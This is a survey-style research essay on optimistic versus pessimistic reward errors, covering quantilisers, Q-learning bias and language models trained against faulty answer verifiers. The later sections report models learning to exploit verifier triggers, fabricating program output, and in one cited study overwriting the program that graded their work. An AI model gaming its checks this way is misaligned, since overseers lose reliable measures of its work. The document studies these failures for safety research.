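Randomising limits the damage from a false signal but does not tell the agent which signal is false. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can identify false signals if it can learn about a situation without being in it. For example, a house robot whose sensor fails in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile, watch what people do, or learn from stories about what people value.

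Suppose a fault in one place affects only what the agent observes from that place, and at most m places are faulty. The agent can then learn every true reward if it can observe each situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2m places. In the second case, at most m of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. Under these conditions, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that failed before shrinks to zero.

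A majority vote corrects signals that are too low as well as those that are too high, so neither error remains dangerous. But the vote fails if all the observers share a mistake, so asking a hundred employees who all got the same voucher is no better than asking one.

### Staying close to a trusted distribution

Everitt and colleagues took the idea of quantilising from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal. The designers supply a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

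Taylor's main result limits the harm from costs that the estimates leave out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantiliser takes no action with a probability above D(a)/q, so

expected hidden cost = Σ (probability of a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected hidden cost under D.

A quantiliser that uses the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the trusted distribution, and one that uses the top 1% has at most a hundred times. This holds even if the designers know nothing about where the hidden costs are. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher estimated value. If a rule took some action with a probability above D(a)/q, it would break the guarantee in a world where only that action had a hidden cost. Under this cap, a rule maximises estimated value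 by giving the highest-rated actions as much probability as it can, as a quantiliser does.

Much of a quantiliser's safety can come from its trusted distribution. Suppose someone has vetted the 1,000 options and removed 900 of the bad ones, leaving ten good and 90 bad, and each of the 100 still has a 1% chance of an estimate that is 2 too high. A maximiser choosing among them still picks a bad option 54% of the time. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth does so only 9% of the time, because on average about one of the top ten is an overrated bad option. Picking at random from all 100 would give a bad option 90% of the time.

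*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap. If only one apple is rotten, the pick is very likely safe, even if you can't vouch for any individual apple. Before choosing q, the designers have to decide how much risk to accept and estimate the expected error, which is difficult. If one trusted action in a thousand is a disaster that the estimates miss, a quantiliser that uses the top 1% could cause a disaster one time in ten.

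### Pessimistic errors and quantilisers

Taylor's bound assumes that the estimates leave out only costs. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) allows them to leave out benefits too. In his model, the true reward is the estimate plus a hidden part, and the designers know only that the hidden part averages at least −k over a person's demonstrations. As he explains in *When to use quantilization*, a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make.

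Carey considers three cases:

- If the hidden part is never positive, the estimates can only be too high. The quantiliser then gets at least its estimated value minus k/q, and no other rule has a better guarantee.
- If the hidden part can be very positive but never below −c, the estimates may be far too low but only slightly too high. A maximiser loses at most c to hidden costs, and imitation loses at most k. One of these two has the best guarantee.
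- If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Pessimistic errors undermine the quantiliser because they can offset optimistic ones in the average. For example, suppose a person takes ten actions equally often. The action with the lowest estimate is underestimated by 9,000, and the other nine are each overestimated by 1,000. The errors average zero, so the demonstrations look safe. But a quantiliser that uses the top tenth takes only the action with the highest estimate, and gets 1,000 less than estimated. MIRI describes a similar weakness in ordinary quantilisers, which do badly when normal actions tend to have very high or very low value.

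Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading reward signals. In each task, the quantiliser ranked recorded human attempts by the signal and learned to imitate the highest-ranked ones. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

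Maximisers trained on these signals exploited all three. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers had higher true reward than the maximisers in every task. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of attempts. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, which was not the task where quantilising helped most. The experiments support limiting how hard an agent optimises a bad signal, but they give only weak evidence that quantilising is better than not optimising it at all.

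A simpler approximation is to draw N actions from the trusted distribution and take the one with the highest estimate. An action is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in a single draw, so the expected hidden cost is at most N times that of the trusted distribution. When good actions are rare, this method needs many draws. Training a quantiliser directly is an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

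Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If harm results only from a certain combination of actions, a quantiliser that samples from the top 10% of actions each time can make a combination of two 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and a combination of six a million times as likely. A quantiliser also never takes an action that the trusted distribution excludes, so it can miss an excellent option that nobody would have tried.

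### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

An agent that can redesign itself may not keep its decision rule. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that having an agent that maximises a goal leads to at least as much expected success at that goal as having one that satisfices it. A satisficer with a hard target could therefore reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to work out how. He concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless rules prevent them from doing this.

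In a commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She enters a game show where a coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round. There she is offered 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse it, and her expected prize would be 9. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

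Others replied that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong answered that it has no reason to remain a satisficer either, since both courses meet the target. Others suggested building the limit into the goal, so that any number of paperclips above 9 counts as 9. Sally would then gain nothing by becoming a maximiser. But this agent already maximises a limited goal, and it might keep using resources to become more certain that it had 9.

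Armstrong's inequality also assumes that the agent's expectations are correct. In the 1,000-option world with ten good options, the maximiser's choice has an average estimate of 2.1 and an average true reward of 0.1, while the satisficer's averages are 1.5 and 0.5. A satisficer that trusted these estimates would overrate the option of becoming a maximiser. It would expect to gain from the change but would lose most of its true reward.

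This objection matters only for agents that can change themselves or build other agents, which the lunch program cannot do. For agents that can, MIRI suggests that quantilising may be more stable, because handing control to a maximiser is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily an effective way to quantilise. If handing over control has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% does it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

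## Experiments: simulated agents that over- or underestimate value

An agent can develop optimistic errors even when every reward it receives is correct. This often happens with Q-learning in multi-step tasks, because the agent learns the value of early actions partly from its own estimates of later ones.

### How Q-learning overestimates

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After the action, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′ and makes the update

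Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) − Q(s, a)].

The estimate moves towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimated value. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts.

Suppose there are eight next actions, each with a true value of 5, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the eight averages 5.78. Lan, Pan and colleagues show in *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) that the average excess for M equally good actions is (M − 1)/(M + 1) times the largest possible error, or 7/9 here.

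This is the optimizer's curse again, but now the overestimate becomes part of the target for the previous action, and then for the one before that. If the estimates at every step had fresh errors of this size, the bias b would settle where b = γ(b + 0.78), which is about 7 when γ is 0.9 and 77 when γ is 0.99.

A uniform bias would be harmless, but in practice the bias is larger where the agent has more actions to choose from or where rewards are noisier. The agent therefore tends to overestimate value in the parts of its world where its estimates are least reliable.

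In Q-learning, a wrong estimate can therefore also act as a wrong signal, because the agent learns the value of earlier actions partly from its estimates of later ones. True rewards still correct the error eventually if the agent stores a separate estimate for every action in every situation and keeps trying them all. This is much less certain when a neural network produces the estimates, because correcting one estimate also changes others.

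### Remedies that err the other way

Thrun and Schwartz described the bias in 1993. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which learns two sets of estimates from different experience. It picks the next action with the highest estimate in the first set and takes that action's value from the second, so a chance overestimate in the first set no longer inflates the target. But if one of the eight actions is better than the rest, the algorithm will sometimes pick a worse one, and the target will be too low on average.

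Double DQN, a 2016 version for neural networks, used an older copy of the same network for the second set of estimates. The copy shares many of the network's errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Nagarajan, White and Machado instead trained two sets of estimates on separate samples of experience. Their agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. They also made the agent update half as often, so the reduced overestimation may not account for the whole gain.

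Robots usually need a different design because their actions are continuous, such as the torque to apply at each joint. In an *actor-critic* method, one network (the critic) estimates the value of actions and another (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) reports that Fujimoto and colleagues found in 2018 that double estimation did not fully remove overestimation in this setting. Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower of their values. If each critic's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the lower value for a given action is too low by an average of one third. The actor offsets some of this underestimation by favouring actions that both critics overrate.

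*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies accepting this bias on the usual grounds that underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, whereas overestimation can drive the actor towards "illusory high-value actions". This argument is close to Christiano's verdict, but it does not hold in every environment.

### A test in which either error can hurt

Lan and colleagues built a very small environment to compare the two biases. The agent starts in situation A and can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to situation B. At B it has eight actions, all of which end the episode with a reward of μ plus a random amount between −1 and 1. In one version μ is +0.1, so the agent should go left. In the other it is −0.1, so the agent should go right. (One passage of the paper gives ±1, but the reported results use ±0.1.)

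They compared Q-learning, double Q-learning and their own method, Maxmin Q-learning, which keeps N estimates of each action's value. Maxmin takes the lowest estimate for each action, then uses the highest of these as the target. Their formula gives the following average biases for eight equally good actions when every estimate has an error between −1 and 1.

| Sets of estimates (N) | Average bias of the target |
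| --- | --- |
| 1 (Q-learning) | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.40 |
| 4 | −0.06 |
| 6 | −0.30 |
| 8 | −0.44 |

All the agents acted randomly 10% of the time, so the best possible agent would go left 95% of the time in the first version and 5% in the second. Lan and colleagues measured how far each agent was from those percentages, averaged over 5,000 runs.

When the uncertain side was worth exploring, Q-learning found the right policy fastest. Maxmin made progress towards it with 2, 4, 6 and 8 sets of estimates, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the uncertain side was not worth exploring, every method found the right policy. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by the Maxmin agents with the most sets of estimates.

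Lan and colleagues attribute double Q-learning's failure to excessive underestimation. The hot stove effect may have contributed. The eight actions at B are equally good, so double Q-learning's estimate would be right on average if the agent sampled them evenly.

The results fit the earlier theory about an agent that learns from true feedback. If μ is −0.1 and the agent averages its rewards, the highest of the eight averages typically stays above zero until the agent has tried each action nearly 70 times. Those visits lose about 54 in total reward, and then the mistake ends. An agent that wrongly avoids the left when μ is +0.1 loses 0.1 per episode for as long as the error lasts. With double Q-learning, the error lasted at least until the end of the experiment.

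If a false signal averaged +0.1 for actions really worth −0.1, Q-learning would be the quickest to settle on the wrong choice, while double Q-learning's tendency to underestimate value would give it some protection.

Lan and colleagues also tested the methods on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step until it does. They added random noise to the reward without changing its average. With little noise, the methods did about equally well. With a noise variance of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, and double Q-learning sometimes needed more than 400 steps even after many episodes of training. Maxmin was much more stable.

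In seven small video games, Maxmin matched or beat the alternatives, although Lan and colleagues chose the best N for each game. In two of them, Pixelcopter and Asterix, agents with a larger N, and so more pessimistic value estimates, learned more slowly at first but ended with higher scores.

Optimism helps in other environments. Parker and Sheppard (2025), in *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule that makes an agent's exploratory actions favour whatever recently turned out better than expected. In one maze, a goal next to the start counted as 2 and a distant goal as 4, with a small penalty per step. Agents using the rule averaged more than 3.8, while agents that explored at random ended with a negative average. The rule directs exploration without raising the agent's value estimates, so this is evidence for optimistic exploration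 rather than for overestimation.

### Optimistic exploration with pessimistic estimates

An agent might get the benefits of both biases by using them for different purposes. Clipped double Q-learning offers a convenient way to vary the bias, because the lower of two values equals their average minus half the difference between them. This generalises to

value used = average of the two critics + β × half the difference between them.

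If the critics give an action values of 10 and 6, the agent uses 6 when β is −1, 8 when β is 0, and 10 when β is +1. A positive β favours actions on which the critics disagree, often ones the agent has rarely tried.

Ciosek and colleagues' *optimistic actor-critic* (2019) uses the higher, optimistic values to explore. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism* (Moskovitz and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of β as a bandit problem. During training, the agent tries several fixed settings and increasingly favours those that produce the most reward per episode. This assumes that the reward reliably indicates which setting is best.

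*Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) uses two actors. An optimistic actor collects experience, and a pessimistic one supplies the critics' training targets and acts during evaluation. A penalty keeps the two similar enough for the optimistic actor's experience to be useful to the pessimistic one.

The experiments compared this agent, DAC, with five others on 30 simulated tasks in which robots walk, handle objects or move human-like muscles. Two of the five (TD3 and SAC) are pessimistic, one is the optimistic actor-critic, and two adjust their pessimism during training. All had the same network design and a million steps of experience, with ten runs per task. DAC reached the best competitor's final score in 60% of the steps, but used about 15% more computing time than SAC.

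Nauman and Cygan then removed parts of DAC and tested it on 15 of the tasks. With only the optimistic actor, the agent scored 8% of the full agent's score at 2 updates per step and 17% at 16. With both actors but no penalty, it scored 42% and 77%. These results seem to support the view that optimism is the more dangerous bias, since pessimistic agents such as SAC learn many of these tasks reasonably well on their own. However, Nauman and Cygan designed the optimistic actor to explore, so using it alone is a harsher test than making an ordinary agent slightly optimistic.

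The tasks also make optimistic exploration unusually low-risk. The simulator's score defines success, so the reward signal can't be false, and a simulated robot that falls over starts again undamaged. DAC's optimistic actor therefore loses only time when it tries overrated actions. Some of those actions could break a physical robot. If the score contained a loophole, the optimistic actor would probably help the agent find it sooner. Taking the lower of the two critics' values would provide little protection, because both critics would have learned from the same false rewards.

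### Do large, well-regularised networks still need pessimism?

Pessimism may partly compensate for unstable neural networks. Engineers can also stabilise networks with general methods known as regularisation. For example, *layer normalisation* rescales the numbers passing through each layer to keep them within a steady range, and a *reset* periodically reinitialises the network's parameters while keeping the stored experience.

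Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 combinations of regularisation methods on 14 tasks, with and without pessimistic critics. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Once an agent had some general regularisation, adding pessimism usually lowered its score. Clipped double Q-learning helped with walking and running tasks but considerably hurt performance in tasks where a robot arm handled objects.

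However, outside the two hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, overestimation was more strongly associated with low scores than any other measure in the study. The results therefore count against pessimism as a remedy more than against the view that overestimation is harmful. They don't prove that overestimation caused the low scores, because the same methods also affected other problems, such as a network's declining ability to learn.

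A larger study, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024), used critics about seven times the usual size on 40 tasks. Its agent, BRO, used the average of its critics' values instead of the lowest, which clipped double Q-learning uses. Restoring clipped double Q-learning was among the most damaging changes tested, and leaving it out did not cause overestimation. Optimistic exploration improved BRO's score by about 10%, but this benefit disappeared when the critic was made about five times larger.

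The dog tasks show how much the network's design matters. The table gives averages for three critic designs, all used in the same agent.

| Critic design | Average estimated value | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRO's regularised network | 58 | 764 |
| Network with spectral normalisation, another stabilising method | 154 | 74 |
| Plain network | 120,000 | 167 |

The plain network's estimates grew far too high for the score it achieved, yet it outscored the second network, whose estimates were far lower. Overestimation this large is a clear sign that training has gone wrong, but its size alone does not determine how badly the agent performs.

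*A Tutorial* (2025) offers an explanation that fits these results. In an agent that keeps collecting experience, overestimation is harmless or even useful for exploration, but it can make the network's parameters grow out of control until the network loses its ability to learn. Normalisation and resets address that problem directly, so there is less reason to make the estimates pessimistic.

Researchers still use pessimism, but newer methods try to limit it. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) uses a single critic and bases the penalty on how random the outcomes are, rather than on how little the agent knows about them. An agent that follows this rule can avoid overestimation without penalising an action just for being unfamiliar. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also penalises variable outcomes, but warns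 that too large a penalty can make the worse of two actions look better. Full pessimism caused this error when the lunch program had to choose permanently from old ratings.

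## Experiments: language models trained with faulty answer checkers

The simulated agents in the last section received correct rewards but made errors in their own estimates. When a language model trains against a verifier, the verifier's mistakes are errors in the reward itself. Researchers can test Christiano's claim fairly directly by deliberately making a verifier err in one direction at a time and measuring what the model learns.

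### Training against a verifier

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier marks each answer 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's marks. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
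4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier instead accepts all eight answers or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

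### Random errors

Suppose the verifier makes its mistakes at random. It accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*. A right answer then has an average mark of 1 − b, and a wrong answer has an average mark of a. The difference between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Subtracting the group average removes whatever the marks have in common, so the model can learn only from J, the difference between the average marks of right and wrong answers. J is 1 with a perfect verifier and 0.7 with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, so these errors shrink the difference by 30%. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update towards right answers but not its direction.

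Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to describe how training proceeds. In the simplest version of their model, p is the probability of a wrong answer, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Then

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- If J is positive, wrong answers die out. Errors slow the learning down but do not change where it ends.
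- If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same marks on average, and training has no direction.
- If J is negative, wrong answers get better marks than right ones and eventually take over.

Both kinds of error reduce J by the same amount, so in this theory neither is more dangerous for the final result. The theory has two limits. First, a model that never produces a right answer has nothing to reinforce, however good the verifier is. Second, many training programs penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a weaker signal lowers final accuracy even if J is positive.

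Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verifier's marks at random and ran each setting five times. At the start of training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
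| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction close to J = 0, as the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment can't show whether the noisier runs would have caught up.

The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do somewhat more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say that this agrees with their theory, but the part they cite predicts that learning late in training is faster when there are no false negatives. The early stage of training explains the result better. While most answers are wrong, a verifier that makes only false negatives seldom gives a 1, and gives it only to right answers. A verifier that makes only false positives also gives a 1 to most of the wrong answers, so a right answer hardly stands out.

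We can estimate the size of this effect from the formula for the advantage, assuming that the model has a 12.8% chance of solving each problem and writes eight answers to each, as in the experiment. With 70% false negatives, the average push towards right answers is 33% as strong as with accurate marks, and with 70% false positives it is 27% as strong. The measured gains were roughly in line with this, at 40% and 23% of the gain with accurate marks. But once the model solves 87% of the problems, the two estimates swap, because false negatives then hide the difference between right and wrong answers more than false positives do. So which kind of random error is more harmful depends on how good the model already is.

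### A comparison that cannot separate the two errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a different kind of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems with three tests each and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With accurate tests, the model's average score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. It was 0.884 when they reversed 20% of the groups, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it, but the average update is still in the right direction as long as fewer than half the groups are reversed.

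They also trained the model with 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each between 5% and 50%. The best scores ranged from 0.781, with both rates at 50%, to 0.906. Ten pairs of combinations have the same two rates swapped. The combination with more false negatives scored higher in six pairs, the one with more false positives in three, and one pair tied.

The differences within these pairs are due to chance, so they aren't evidence that false positives are worse. For each group of answers, the program made two random decisions, one for each kind of error. When it applied only one kind, every answer in the group got the same mark (a pass for a false positive, a fail for a false negative), and the model learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two error rates therefore makes practically no difference to the training signal.

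Plesner and colleagues explain this and warn against inferring a general preference from the grid. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, nevertheless cites their paper as advising people to put precision first, that is, to make sure accepted answers are right.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Many real answer checkers make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, whereas it can't learn to exploit random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error.

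The researchers used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check the true answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step and four per question. The table shows pass@1, the percentage of new questions that each model then answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
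| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that do not use it | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

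The random errors mostly delayed learning, and neither false positives nor false negatives were worse for both models. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, since the model first gave up the layout that the verifier rejected and then learned arithmetic from accurate marks.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, the model soon learned to produce them. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer. Every answer in a group then usually got a mark of 1, which left the model little to learn from, so its accuracy stopped improving well below the level it reached with an accurate verifier.

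With the trigger "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and continued with mostly correct working. It also stopped improving early. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up the program's output. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054, but the correct result is 79.637. Both models ended training far worse than they started.

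These patterns held in three repeated runs, with two other training methods, and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They support the asymmetry in Christiano's argument for errors in the reward signal, because the models learned to avoid undeserved rewards of 0 and to collect undeserved rewards of 1.

The number of errors a verifier made at the start did not predict how much it harmed the trained model. In one test, Egashira and colleagues changed a verifier that accepted nearly right answers on both sides of the correct one, so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. These models probably learned to aim to one side of the right answer.

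### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. They take all the answers that contain a trigger t, calculate the advantage each would have if the marks were accurate, and average them:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t.

In the earlier group of eight, right answers had an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. A trigger phrase that appears in one right answer and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.58, which falls to −0.58 if the phrase appears only in wrong answers. When the value is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than average, so a model that learns to use the trigger also learns some good habits, whereas with a negative value it learns bad ones.

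To test this, they measured how often OLMo used various three-word phrases before training and chose about 60 that appeared in 5% to 15% of its answers. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. These four phrases are typical.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
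| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The two common triggers, "To the result" and "reason step by", had similar effects to "Certainly" and "python". "To the result" often appears in correct working, and the model that learned to use it stopped improving too early. The model with the trigger "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions without answering the question.

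Among the rarer triggers, "add the first" became more common, since it appears in good answers, and the model again stopped improving early. But with "let me verify", which appears mostly in poor answers, the model learned to give right answers without using the phrase and finished close to the level it would have reached with an accurate verifier.

### Are rare optimistic errors catastrophic?

Christiano wrote that optimistic errors are catastrophic even if they are extremely rare at first. The phrase "Let me verify" is a counterexample, since it didn't become common in the model's answers even though the verifier rewarded every answer that contained it. Egashira and colleagues found that the rarer triggers linked to wrong answers tended not to become common.

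Rewards in these experiments can't exceed 1, so a wrong answer never earns more than a right one. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, when several ways of answering earn equal rewards, training favours the one that was most common at the start. They apply this to different correct methods, but it should also apply to a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. If 20% of answers are right and 5% contain a trigger, the model has more opportunities to learn to answer correctly. The advantage of using the trigger also shrinks as more answers earn a 1.

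If this is correct, a rare trigger is more dangerous when honest success is even rarer, as it would be on very hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments consistent with this, in which a model could overwrite the program that graded its work. The model's early attempts to do so failed and it stopped trying, but later it tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when the model had few chances to earn reward honestly.

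The protection also depends on rewards being capped at 1. The boat-racing game had no such cap, and circling the lagoon scored about 20% more than a winning strategy, so playing as intended couldn't earn as much.

A trigger has even less effect when the verifier accepts it only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" answers half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it and reached nearly the same accuracy as with an accurate verifier. At that rate, a wrong answer with the trigger gets an average mark of 0.5, which is below the group average once more than half of the model's answers are right. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training took much longer but no longer collapsed completely.

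But 5% is rare only compared with the other triggers in the study. A model that writes 256 answers per step uses such a phrase about 13 times per step. Christiano had much rarer errors in mind, which the model might never come across.

### Errors that training never meets

On Turner's account in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a loophole that never comes up in training has no effect on the model. Egashira and colleagues provide a direct test. They repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python", and its accuracy improved much as it would have with an accurate verifier. The same fault had ruined the two models that sometimes wrote the word.

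This supports Turner's claim about the effect of errors that a model never encounters. It doesn't settle his further claim that a trained model will not come to value reward for its own sake, because the experiment measured the model's accuracy, not its goals.

The protection this gives depends on the length of training. Each of the main runs in this study produced 128,000 answers, so a trigger that appears in one answer in a million had about a 12% chance of appearing during a run. Even then, a single undeserved reward may not be enough to make the model produce the trigger regularly.

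A model can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. So how often a behaviour occurs at the start of reinforcement learning, which matters so much for rare triggers, depends on what the model has already learned to imitate.

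### False positives that did little harm

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, and each worked on every question. A gap in a real set of programming tests usually lets through only certain wrong programs for a particular task.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied gaps of this kind by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python tasks. One version received its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a larger set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

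The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75. Some of the apparent false positives came from faults in the larger test set, but Zhang audited all 2,821 and found that about 48% were wrong programs. So the model trained with the original tests received a good deal of undeserved reward without becoming noticeably worse.

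The rate of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first few steps. The untrained model also produced the same kinds of wrong program, and the 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were all different. The rate probably didn't grow because a reward for one bug in one task doesn't teach the model a habit it can use elsewhere, whereas "python" worked on every sum. Two other small models gave similar results on the main measurements. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to find gaps in the checker, and Zhang makes no claim about them.

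### When false negatives do harm

Christiano made an exception for pessimistic errors that rule out the only way to a good outcome. If a verifier rejects every answer in some field, such as geometry, all the answers in each group get the same mark, so the model learns nothing about that field. Egashira and colleagues note that training on such a field can at best level off.

A milder version of this can happen with hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which verifiers without an answer key rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. A model trained with such a verifier would often get no reward for right answers to the hardest problems, where it has the most to learn.

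Other false negatives lowered final accuracy without blocking a whole field. On arithmetic, OLMo reached 93.5% with an accurate verifier but only 80.0% with one that rejected half of its correct answers at random. It reached 84.6% when the verifier rejected correct answers that lacked a certain layout, although the same fault hardly affected Qwen. Longer training might have closed these gaps. The survey also includes a study in which repairing a real rule-based checker's false negatives raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

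A model may also learn an odd way to avoid false negatives. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier rejected any answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, so by that measure the error only delayed their progress. But if the designers wanted readable English answers, the workaround made the answers worse in a way the arithmetic score doesn't measure.

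The two kinds of error can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the verifier that rejected English with the "Certainly" trigger, so an English answer got a 0 even if it contained the trigger. Qwen again switched to Chinese, which kept it from using "Certainly", and its learning was merely delayed. The trigger alone had only limited OLMo's progress, but with the combined verifier OLMo collapsed completely.

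These cases show that false negatives can be harmful, mostly because the model fails to learn. Every model in the table that trained with false negatives alone ended far above its starting point, while the "python" trigger destroyed an ability that both models already had.

### Adding occasional accurate marks

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty verifier and an accurate one. Using the accurate verifier on one step in ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. With "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the accurate verifier on every second step.

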